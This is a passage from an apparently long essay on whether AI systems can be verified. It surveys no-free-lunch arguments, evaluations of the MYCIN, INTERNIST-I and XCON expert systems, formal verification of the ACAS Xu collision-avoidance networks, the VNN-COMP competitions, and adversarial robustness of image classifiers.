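Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to turn Rice's theorem into a law about generality. He accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though perhaps not in any reasonable time. His main argument is that no algorithm can take a system that rewrites its own code, and is already known to be safe, and decide whether it will still be safe after its next change. Only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing could then have a lasting certificate of safety. He counts such a system as narrow,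 which would make a chatbot with frozen weights narrow no matter how many subjects it covers.

The argument also has a gap, which shows in his own example. There, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and the change turns any program into one that gives an output for at most one input. The change therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so its effect on a program known to be safe is trivial to decide. No algorithm can decide, however, whether an arbitrary program was safe before the change.

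### The no-free-lunch theorems

All learning algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, according to the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a spam filter has to label ten new messages, and all 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) possible sets of correct labels are equally likely. Whatever the filter predicts for a message, the prediction is correct in half of these sets, so every filter has an average accuracy of 50%.

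Floridi takes the No Free Lunch theorems to mean that absolute generality sacrifices guaranteed performance on specific tasks. But the theorems assume that all problems are equally likely, and in that case a narrow filter does no better than a broad one. Wolpert, who published the first of the theorems, writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that they should not be read as advocating that assumption. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the problems that people actually give it.

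Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems have enough in common for one algorithm to fit many of them. Almost all possible datasets are close to random, so no program can compress them much, whereas real datasets compress well. To see how far this shared structure extends, the researchers rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, into images and trained computer-vision networks on them. Although the tables had no spatial structure for these networks to exploit, the researchers could still derive mathematical guarantees that accounted for most of the networks' performance on new data.

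Wolpert would object that a preference for simple patterns is itself an assumption about the world, which no theorem can justify without further assumptions. He is right, but experiments can support this preference. Whether a single general learner can do well is therefore an empirical question about real problems, which we cannot answer by averaging over all possible problems.

### Moving the complexity elsewhere

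*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) proposes that designers cannot maximise generality, accuracy and simplicity at the same time, so a broad system can be accurate only by being less simple. Thorngate had already argued in social psychology in 1976 that no theory can be general, accurate and simple all at once, and Levins had described a similar tension in ecological models ten years before that.

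Their main example is BloombergGPT, a language model trained mainly on financial data. It was more accurate than the general-purpose GPT-3 on financial tasks but weaker outside finance, which fits a simple trade-off between generality and accuracy. GPT-4 then outperformed BloombergGPT on specialised financial tasks while remaining strong on general ones. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's much greater complexity, including more varied data and more computing power for training. The example is evidence against any rule that a broader model must be less accurate, but it cannot isolate the effect of breadth because GPT-4 was also newer.

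Hasan and colleagues argue that language models shift this complexity to other people and places. The person typing into a chat window sees none of it, so the model can seem to escape the trade-off. At the bank Morgan Stanley, a tool called Debrief gives a financial adviser a meeting summary, a draft email and updated client records about forty seconds after a conversation with a client. The tool depends on data pipelines that have to satisfy regulators, procedures for managing the risk of model errors, and an oversight group drawn from several disciplines. Some of the hidden complexity can also reappear as unexpected failures, which only someone who understands the underlying system can fix.

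This is a useful account of who does the extra work that generality creates, but it is hard to refute. Whenever a broad system proves both accurate and easy to use, defenders of the idea can say that the complexity must be somewhere else. Testing the idea would mean measuring the total work that a broad system requires and comparing it with the total for the narrow systems it replaces. At Morgan Stanley, that would include the time the oversight group spends as well as the time the advisers save.

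## MYCIN, INTERNIST-I and XCON, three expert systems

The mistakes of three expert systems from the 1970s and 1980s are unusually well documented. MYCIN, from Stanford University, advised doctors on two kinds of infection. INTERNIST-I, from the University of Pittsburgh, tried to diagnose almost anything a specialist in internal medicine might see. XCON completed and checked orders for computers, and its makers kept extending it to new models. We can roughly compare a narrow system with a broad one using the two medical programs, while XCON shows what happened to one system as its scope grew. All three used knowledge that people had written down and could read, which ought to have made them easy to verify.

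### MYCIN's rules and its blinded test

MYCIN first covered bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and later also meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to start treatment before a laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to choose drugs that would work against the likely organisms. One of its best-known rules is, roughly, that if the organism turns purple in a Gram stain, is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

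The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a specialist's judgement of the strength of the evidence on a scale that runs up to 1. If another rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.4, MYCIN closes 40% of the remaining gap to 1, which gives 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The factors were informed guesses, but *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by the program's makers, reports that MYCIN's decisions on a set of meningitis cases hardly changed when two colleagues tried a wide range of settings.

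The team's first two evaluations used blood infections. In each, specialists reviewed the program's advice on about 15 patients, and their approval rate was around 75%. The team was disappointed, because it wanted at least 90% before any clinical use. But *Evaluating the Performance of a Computer-Based Consultant* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 1979), the published report of the later evaluation, states that MYCIN's recommendations met experts' standards of acceptable practice 90.9% of the time. Neither number is very informative on its own. The reviewers knew they were judging a computer, and one objected that it had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was. Nobody had scored human specialists in the same way, so nobody knew whether 75% was poor or about as good as anyone could get.

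The meningitis test fixed both problems. A doctor who did not know the program's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*). MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from written summaries of these cases. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made nine human prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced ten of them.

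The evaluators found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. Human prescribers scored from 30% (the student) to 62.5% (the best faculty specialist), and the treatment the patients had received scored 57.5%. MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, far too small to call it the better prescriber. But on these cases it prescribed about as well as the specialists.

MYCIN also covered every treatable organism in all ten cases. So did the doctors who had treated the patients, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Still, ten cases without a failure are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in four. Yu and colleagues add that several hundred other cases confirmed the program's competence, but they give no ratings for these.

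### Why the experts disagreed

The top score was only 65% partly because the evaluators disagreed with one another. On average, two evaluators gave the same verdict on a prescription 59% of the time. They approved about 54% of all prescriptions, so two evaluators approving at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time.

The choice of cases partly explains this. In six of the ten, a smear of the spinal fluid had shown no organism, so doctors had to judge from the patient's condition and history. Specialists also differ in how cautious they are. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four evaluators chose penicillin alone. The other four wanted a second antibiotic until the laboratory identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

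MYCIN's developers looked for a pattern in the evaluators' disagreement that they could correct for. Differences in strictness did not explain it, and the evaluators showed only a slight tendency to divide into schools of thought. In 22 instances, an evaluator gave different verdicts on identical treatments for the same patient, perhaps because the doses differed, which the evaluators had been told to ignore. The evaluators' own prescriptions averaged only 70% when scored against one another's opinions. A target of 90% had therefore been unrealistic, and MYCIN's 65% was not far below what leading specialists could achieve.

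The team decided to count MYCIN as correct whenever it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong, because the laboratory result would not have settled who was right. A doctor who treats for the four most likely organisms may have made a sound decision even if the culture grows a fifth that no expert expected. Patients also sometimes die despite the best treatment or recover despite the wrong one. MYCIN's narrow scope limited the situations it had to handle but did not provide a precise specification. Although the program dealt with only one disease in this test, its evaluators had the same difficulty as people judging whether a letter is tactful.

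### INTERNIST-I and its scores

In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) describe a much broader program. After 15 person-years of work, it contained profiles of over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, such as symptoms and test results. They note that nobody had successfully adapted a narrow medical program for more general use, so they made theirs broad from the start.

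Each finding in a disease profile is rated for evoking strength (how strongly it suggests the disease) and frequency (how often patients with the disease have it). It also has an import rating (how much it needs an explanation in any patient). The program converts these ratings into points as follows.

| Rating | Finding present and in the profile (evoking strength) | Expected finding absent (frequency) | Finding present but not in the profile (import) |
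|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

In the published profile of alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation that heavy drinking can cause, recent drinking has an evoking strength of 2, jaundice 1, tenderness over the liver 2 and spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin 2. For a patient with all four findings, the disease scores 10 + 4 + 10 + 10 = 34 points. If the patient has no fever, the program subtracts 15, because most people with the disease have one (frequency 4). If the patient also has one finding of medium importance that the disease does not explain (import 3), it subtracts another 10, which leaves a score of 9. A liver biopsy that shows Mallory bodies, which are clumps of protein in the cells (evoking strength 3), would raise the score to 29.

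The program compares a disease's total only with those of its competitors, the other diseases that could account for the same findings. If there are any, it selects the leading disease only when that disease is at least 90 points ahead, slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that occurs in no other disease. Otherwise it prompts for more information. After selecting a disease, it sets aside the findings that the disease explains and starts again on the rest, since a patient may have several diseases at once.

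This arithmetic is easy to follow, but its effects are much harder to foresee. For example, people with high blood levels of a certain form of bilirubin usually also have bilirubin in their urine. The program awards points for both findings as if they were separate evidence, which gives too much weight to the most common explanation. This problem isn't visible in any single entry in a disease profile.

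### The test on hospital cases

Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. (Microsoft was still using cases from the same journal to test diagnostic AI in 2026.) The patients had 43 major diagnoses in total, each either confirmed by pathologists or universally accepted by doctors. The researchers compared the program with the hospital's own clinicians and with the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal. A tentative answer counted as correct if the right disease was first on the list.

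| Result | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnoses of diseases the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 58% of the diagnoses, the clinicians 65% and the discussants 81%. Miller and colleagues thought it had done remarkably well for such simple methods but was not reliable enough for clinical use.

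INTERNIST-I's most frequent error, which occurred six times, was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Low potassium can help bring on that disorder, so the program should have searched for a separate cause of the low potassium. It also worked on one group of findings at a time and could not withdraw a diagnosis when contrary evidence appeared. These weaknesses are serious in a program for patients with several interacting diseases, and would affect a program for a single disease less.

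The test also excluded 23 of the 42 consecutive cases the researchers had reviewed, because at least one major diagnosis in each was missing from the program's knowledge base. On all 42 cases, the program would therefore have missed a major diagnosis in at least 23. The knowledge base covered an estimated 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a case involves three major diagnoses, and each has a 75% chance of being covered, the chance that all three are covered is only 0.75<sup>3</sup>, or 42%. Excluding cases was a fair way to test the program's reasoning, but a doctor can't exclude patients in this way, because nobody knows beforehand which of them have a disease that is missing from the knowledge base.

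MYCIN matched specialists on meningitis and INTERNIST-I fell well short of them across internal medicine, which fits the failure claim, but the results are hard to compare because the programs did different jobs. MYCIN chose treatments, and an evaluator could accept several for the same patient, while INTERNIST-I had to name specific diseases. Both teams chose hard cases, but INTERNIST-I's cases from the journal were published diagnostic puzzles, and the strongest human scores came from experts who had discussed them in print. INTERNIST-I was only three diagnoses behind the hospital's own clinicians. Neither team describes a test of both programs on the same meningitis patients.

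A larger test, *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994), ran four broad programs on 105 difficult cases from specialists. One of them, QMR, was a descendant of INTERNIST-I. Depending on the program, the list of suggested diagnoses included the correct one in 52% to 71% of cases. On average, experts considered only 19% to 37% of the suggestions relevant, but each program also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of. A doctor could have used such a list as a reminder of possible diagnoses, but could not have relied on it to choose one. Broad diagnostic programs were still unreliable more than a decade after INTERNIST-I, although this test cannot show whether their breadth was the cause, because it also did not include a narrow program.

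### XCON as its scope grew

Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers in so many combinations of parts that most orders were unique. Before building each computer, staff had to identify any parts missing from the order and work out where everything went in the cabinets. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program called R1, later XCON, to do this for a single model, the VAX-11/780. McDermott's 1980 paper, *R1*, reports that the program had 772 rules and a catalogue of 420 components, about 90 of which appeared in a typical order. One rule connects a disk drive with two ports to two controllers if the drive has no controller and two suitable ones are free.

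Most of the work went into unusual orders. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* (1981) that a prototype with about 250 rules could configure simple systems, but he had to triple its knowledge to handle complex ones. The number of rules is only a rough guide to scope, though. In 1980 his team rewrote the program with about 500 rules, and it could do slightly more than the old version. By December it had about 850 rules, as the team filled gaps and added the ability to configure a second VAX model, plan the floor layout and follow customers' special instructions. Polit, a Digital employee, puts the total in *R1 And Beyond* at 2,500 rules a few years later, when XCON configured all the VAX-11 computers Digital made in the United States. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and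 Jensen, 1987).

The best figures for XCON's accuracy come from its early days. In October and November 1979, Digital gave it 50 recent orders, and six experts found 12 mistakes in its work, so at least 38 of the orders (76%) were right. Ten of the mistakes concerned details finer than those the human staff worked out. McDermott corrected the faults, and XCON then configured the affected orders properly. People at Digital expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon, but between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders, which disturbed many people at the company.

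This probably wasn't a sharp decline in XCON's performance. The problems fell fairly evenly into five groups, and two of these were not the program's fault: mistakes in the order data and misunderstandings by the person who filed the report. The other three were wrong component descriptions, wrong rules and missing rules. These three made up about three-fifths of the 40%, or 24%, the same rate as the 12 mistakes in 50 orders in the test. XCON may therefore have been doing about as well in the factory as in the test, on orders that had become more complex. It was wrong to expect that correcting the 12 faults would bring it close to 90%, because, as McDermott explains, it had so far processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

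Later sources describe XCON's performance only in general terms. Polit calls the program dependable and far superior to the 1980 version, and Soloway and colleagues call its performance satisfactory. These sources contain no evidence that XCON failed more often as its scope grew, though its maintainers were constantly correcting it.

Changing the program became the main difficulty. Digital kept bringing out new products, so the rules had to keep changing. Wright (1993) cites the company's estimate that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year. If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, the maintainers have to update about 12 rules every working day. Wright regards the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid as the approach's most serious drawback, and Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. By 1987 Digital had developed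 a new rule language, RIME, and was writing XCON's successor in it to make changes easier.

Every change also weakened the evidence from earlier tests. MYCIN's developers had found that new rules can interact unexpectedly with old ones and worsen results on cases a program used to handle well. They recommended keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them after each change. But someone has to establish the right answer for each case, and for XCON a new cabinet or cable could change that answer. The experts in 1979 had needed about 58 hours to review 50 orders, so they could not have repeated the review for each day's changes.

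XCON's rules were readable, but a maintainer could understand each one and still not know what a thousand of them would do in sequence. McDermott reports that XCON applied an average of 1,056 rules to each order in the 1979 test, and that on average any of three rules could follow a given rule.

### Checking the rules automatically

Programs can search for some kinds of mistakes that people miss. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a checker for ONCOCIN, a Stanford expert system that advised on treating cancer patients in trials of experimental therapies. One ONCOCIN rule reduces a drug dose to 75% of the previous dose if a chemotherapy cycle is the first after an interrupted cycle and the patient's blood counts do not call for a reduction.

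The checker collects all the rules that set the same value in the same context, such as the dose of the drug Cytoxan in a particular combination of drugs. It lists every condition in these rules and makes a table with one row for each combination of answers. In each row, it enters the conclusions of the rules that apply. Two rules conflict if they give different conclusions in the same row, and an empty row may mean that a rule is missing. The checker also flags duplicate rules and rules that only add a restriction to another rule with the same conclusion.

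The published example for Cytoxan has three conditions: whether the blood counts call for a lower dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation. Each condition has two possible answers, so the table has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows. The checker found one pair of conflicting rules, one redundant pair and two rows without a rule. It could describe the situations that lacked a rule, but an oncologist had to supply the doses.

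Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows in the table, because every existing row splits into a "yes" row and a "no" row. Ten conditions need 1,024 rows, and twenty need more than a million. One XCON rule that McDermott prints, for fitting a circuit board into a cabinet, has eight conditions. A table for that rule alone would have 256 rows, and related rules would add more conditions.

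Dividing the rules into separate groups keeps the tables manageable. A hundred groups of three conditions need only 800 rows in total, whereas a single conclusion that depended on all 300 conditions would need a table of 2<sup>300</sup> rows, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. A large rule base can therefore be fairly easy to check if its parts are independent, for much the same reason that Leroy's team could prove its compiler correct one pass at a time.

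In practice, ONCOCIN's checker identified missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also revealed conflicts and duplicates, usually because somebody had assigned a rule to the wrong context. The specialists found the tables much easier to understand than a list of separate rules. But a checker of this kind can report missing rules for impossible patients, such as pregnant men, unless someone tells it which combinations to ignore.

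Deciding whether a flagged item is a mistake takes some knowledge of the subject. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, treat such items as symptoms of probable errors. For example, a rule may look redundant because its author forgot to include a condition. The effect of a duplicate rule also depends on the system. Duplicates did no immediate harm in ONCOCIN, which stopped at the first rule that applied. In MYCIN, a second copy of the streptococcus rule would have counted the same evidence twice and raised the certainty factor from 0.7 to 0.91.

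Some conflicts appear only when several rules act in a chain, and a table for one conclusion will not reveal them. A rule base the size of XCON's has about 19 million pairs of rules, not counting longer chains. Preece and colleagues say that people cannot be expected to check large rule bases reliably, and they survey later programs that looked for a wider range of faults but took more computing time.

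These checks examine the logic of the rules, not whether the medicine or engineering in them is correct. A dosage table with no missing entries or conflicts can still give the wrong dose in every row. Preece and colleagues therefore recommend running automatic checks before testing on real cases, not instead of it. Suwa and colleagues warn that even hundreds of test cases can rarely guarantee an error-free rule base.

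## Proving properties of ACAS Xu, a small aviation network

Unlike XCON, a neural network has no rules to read, but researchers have proved that certain properties of some small networks hold for every input in a given range. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, which advises drones on how to turn to avoid other aircraft.

### Turn advice from 45 networks

ACAS Xu gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice.

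The designers computed scores for the advice in advance and stored them in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) explains that this table is too large for current avionics and that neural networks trained to approximate it did as well in simulation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts the networks at less than 3 megabytes and the table at over 2 gigabytes. The networks were an early prototype, and engineers are still looking for the best way to shrink the table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes replacing it with diagrams built from yes-or-no questions.

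The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the five remaining variables as inputs, has 300 neurons across six hidden layers, and outputs a score for each of the five possible advisories. The prototype issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if the system had handled all of them correctly, the rule of three would only support a failure rate below about 1 in 500,000, and only for encounters like those simulated. Katz and colleagues add that the networks' inputs are continuous, so a network could give bad advice at a point between any two that a tester has tried.

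### Splitting a network into linear cases

Each hidden neuron in these networks is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get *z*, then outputs max(0, *z*). The neuron is either on, and outputs *z*, or off, and outputs 0. Once we know which neurons are on, we can write the whole network as linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, can determine whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution.

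Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex, which extends the simplex method to handle ReLUs. To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If the search rules out every case, the property holds for all inputs in the range being checked. If it finds a violation, engineers can study the input that caused it.

The researchers illustrate the method on a network with one input, *x*, and two neurons, whose outputs add up to

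*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

This formula gives the absolute value of *x*, so the paper's description of the output as always identical to the input is right only when *x* is not negative. Suppose *x* can be anything from −1 to 2, and we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 2. There are four cases.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible *x* | Output *y* | Can *y* exceed 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
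| On | Off | 0 to 2 | *x* | No, it is at most 2 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −*x* | No, it is at most 1 |
| On | On | 0 only | 0 | No |
| Off | Off | 0 only | 0 | No |

Four small checks cover infinitely many inputs. If the limit were 1.5 instead of 2, the first case would have a solution, such as *x* = 1.8, and the property would be false.

A network with *n* neurons has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, which is about 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

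Reluplex avoids most of the cases in practice, partly by tracking the range of values that each neuron can receive. If *x* in the example lies between 0.5 and 2, the first neuron must be on and the second off, so only one case remains. In the ACAS Xu networks, after the solver had split on about 10% of the neurons, the ranges often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

The solver also delays splitting. It starts from a trial solution that may break the ReLU rule and repairs it step by step. Suppose we ask whether any *x* from 0 to 1 gives a *y* of at least 0.5. The solver starts with every value at 0 and raises *y* to 0.5. It can then set the first neuron's output to 0.5, which requires *x* to be 0.5. The second neuron now receives −0.5 and outputs 0, so the values satisfy every constraint without a split. In the experiments, Reluplex split on a neuron only after five repairs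 to it had not been enough.

These shortcuts made solving much faster. On eight simple test problems with a four-hour limit, the best of five existing solvers solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that engineers would want the networks to have. The third, for example, requires a network not to answer "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. With distance *ρ* in feet, angles *θ* (the intruder's direction) and *ψ* (its relative heading) in radians, and speeds *v* in feet per second, the situation is

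1500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v*<sub>own</sub> ≥ 980, *v*<sub>int</sub> ≥ 960

and the requirement is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The times below are totals for the checks that finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held on 41, unfinished on 4 | 110 |
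| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | Held | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone follows: not "clear" | 42 | Held | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Held | 50 |
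| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, previous advice a strong turn: "clear" | 1 | Held | 5.5 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in neither. The checks took about ten days of computing in total.

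The failure of property 8 exposed a fault in the network, which disagreed with the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already suggested this, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They accepted the 35 failures of property 2 because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and so may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. On this account, the requirement was wrong. A certifier might want a better reason for dropping a requirement after the system has failed it. Whether or not the decision was justified, experts had trouble specifying correct behaviour even for a task this narrow.

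A failed property also doesn't show how often the network fails, because one bad input refutes a property, however rarely a drone would meet that input in flight. These results therefore provide little evidence about the failure claim, but they are much more relevant to the verification claim.

The proofs were possible largely because each input is a physical quantity with a known range, so an engineer can write a statement about two aircraft as a few inequalities. Nobody knows how to write "there is a pedestrian in this picture" as inequalities on 150,528 pixel values. The networks were also small, partly because engineers had divided the table among several of them for speed. ACAS Xu is a partial exception to Johnson and Butler's rule that engineers have to design a system for formal verification, since its networks were trained in the ordinary way and happened to be simple enough to verify.

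### What the proofs leave out

The proofs start from the numbers a network receives, so they don't cover sensor errors. If a sensor reports an intruder at twice its real distance, the network may give advice that suits the reported distance rather than the real one.

The list of properties also leaves large gaps. Six of the ten cover only one network out of 45, and all ten cover only some of the possible encounters. Even property 3 is weaker than it seems. Two aircraft that meet its conditions approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away, so they have less than a second left. In that time, even a strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways. The property also allows any advice except "clear of conflict", so a network that advised turning towards the intruder would satisfy it.

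Whether the aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories, how the drone responds and what the intruder does. Katz and colleagues leave this question for later work, and suggest combining their method with an existing analysis of the regions in which collisions cannot occur. They also acknowledge a weakness in their solver, which rounds numbers as it calculates. They monitored the rounding errors but could not guarantee that the solver's answers were correct.

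### Larger networks and the properties people prove about them

Since 2020, developers of such tools have compared them at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The tools have become much faster. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem within a limit of 116 seconds each. These included the five checks that Reluplex could not finish in 2017. The set had grown to 186 problems because the organisers apply the first four properties to all 45 networks. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Faster hardware and better methods both contributed to the speedup. Most of the best tools now use graphics processors to calculate bounds on many neurons at once, and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

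The tools can also handle much larger networks than they could in 2017. The table compares four of the 25 problem sets in the 2025 competition.

| Network | Parameters | What a proof would establish | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable turn advice over ranges of distance, angle and speed | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same label after small changes to chosen pixels of one picture | 18 of 18 |
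| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The same label after a tiny change to any or all pixels of one picture | 125 of 200 |
| Safety checks for simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | From every state the network marks as safe, the machine obeys its limits and stays safe | 12 of 12 |

VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, with about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but each proof about it covers only one picture and its near neighbours. The controller networks are smaller than those of ACAS Xu, and their properties cover every state within set bounds. So network size has grown far more than the scope of the properties people specify, and the broadest guarantees are still limited to tiny networks. Katz and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2017. They could prove that small input changes had little effect around single points in an ACAS Xu network,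 but could prove this for all inputs at once only on smaller networks. To prove the broader property, they had to analyse two copies of the network side by side, without a narrow input range to simplify the analysis.

Besides size, complicated operations can make a network hard to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The two transformers in the competition were far smaller than VGG-16, and their proposers had removed layers to make them easier to verify. The best tool still left 75 of the 200 problems unsolved, though the proposers had also removed the easiest problems. In the records from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), one tool reported proofs for many of the transformer problems in under 1.5 seconds each, including some that no other tool solved.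 Larger networks may also become possible to verify as researchers borrow techniques for dividing a model among many processors, the subject of *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026).

A proof that only one tool reports calls for some caution, because the tools themselves have bugs. In 2025 the team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, contributed 50 problems in which every property was false and the counterexamples were hidden. One other tool reported proofs for 12 of them, and another for 18. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that can be checked by a separate program, like the checker Leroy described for compilers. Some tools can already produce such proofs, and Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, cut their size by 37% to 82%.

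### Proofs about language models

The 2025 competition included no large language model. The closest problems involved two classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and the other for medical queries. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. The proposers reworded a sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the points, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The best tool settled all 1,080 problems, and in 647 of them the classifier gave a wrong answer somewhere in the box.

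Even a successful proof here covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample does not necessarily correspond to a question that would fool the classifier.

*BEAVER* (2025) describes a tool for checking language models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and therefore to each complete answer. The tool explores the likeliest answers to a given prompt and uses a separate program to check whether each has a required property. If the acceptable answers it finds have a total probability of 0.90 and the unacceptable ones a total of 0.04, the model's chance of giving an acceptable answer must lie between 0.90 and 0.96, because the remaining answers have a total probability of only 0.06. With the same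 computing budget, the number of prompts the tool certified as risky was up to 7.6 times the number certified by a method based on random sampling.

This is a real guarantee about a language model, and could be useful for a prompt that a company sends thousands of times a day. But it covers one prompt at a time, and a slightly different wording needs a new analysis. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that attempts to verify language models still rely mainly on probing and testing. It links these models mathematically to a simpler kind of machine and provides a statistical test of whether two models produce the same distribution of text. Such a test could show that a compressed model still behaves like the original, but not that either gives good advice.

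## Image classifiers and the effect of broader training

Image classifiers have no equivalent of the ACAS Xu requirements, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show a cat. Researchers therefore either check a much weaker property that they can define exactly, or have people label a sample of pictures and count the classifier's mistakes.

### A substitute for the missing specification

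The weaker property is that small changes to one picture do not change its label. If *f*(*x*) is the label for the picture *x*, and *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the change to its *i*-th colour value, the requirement is

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) whenever |*δ*<sub>*i*</sub>| ≤ *ε* for every *i*

A common choice for *ε* is 4/255, which lets each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, move up or down by at most 4. People hardly notice such a change, but it can make a classifier mislabel the picture. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains that an attacker can often find an imperceptible change that makes a network give a wrong label with high confidence. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which an algorithm repeatedly searches for the most damaging change within the limit and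 adjusts the network to label the altered picture correctly.

For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a proof of this property covers up to about 10<sup>143,600</sup> variants, but they all look like the same photograph. If the cat turns its head or the photographer steps to the left, many pixels change by far more than 4 and the proof no longer applies. The property also doesn't require the label to be right, so a network that labels every picture "cat" satisfies it.

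Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training brought networks closer to human perception in some respects. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of robust ImageNet classifiers, argues that a network can resist small changes to an image without sorting images the way people do.

### New photographs for an old test

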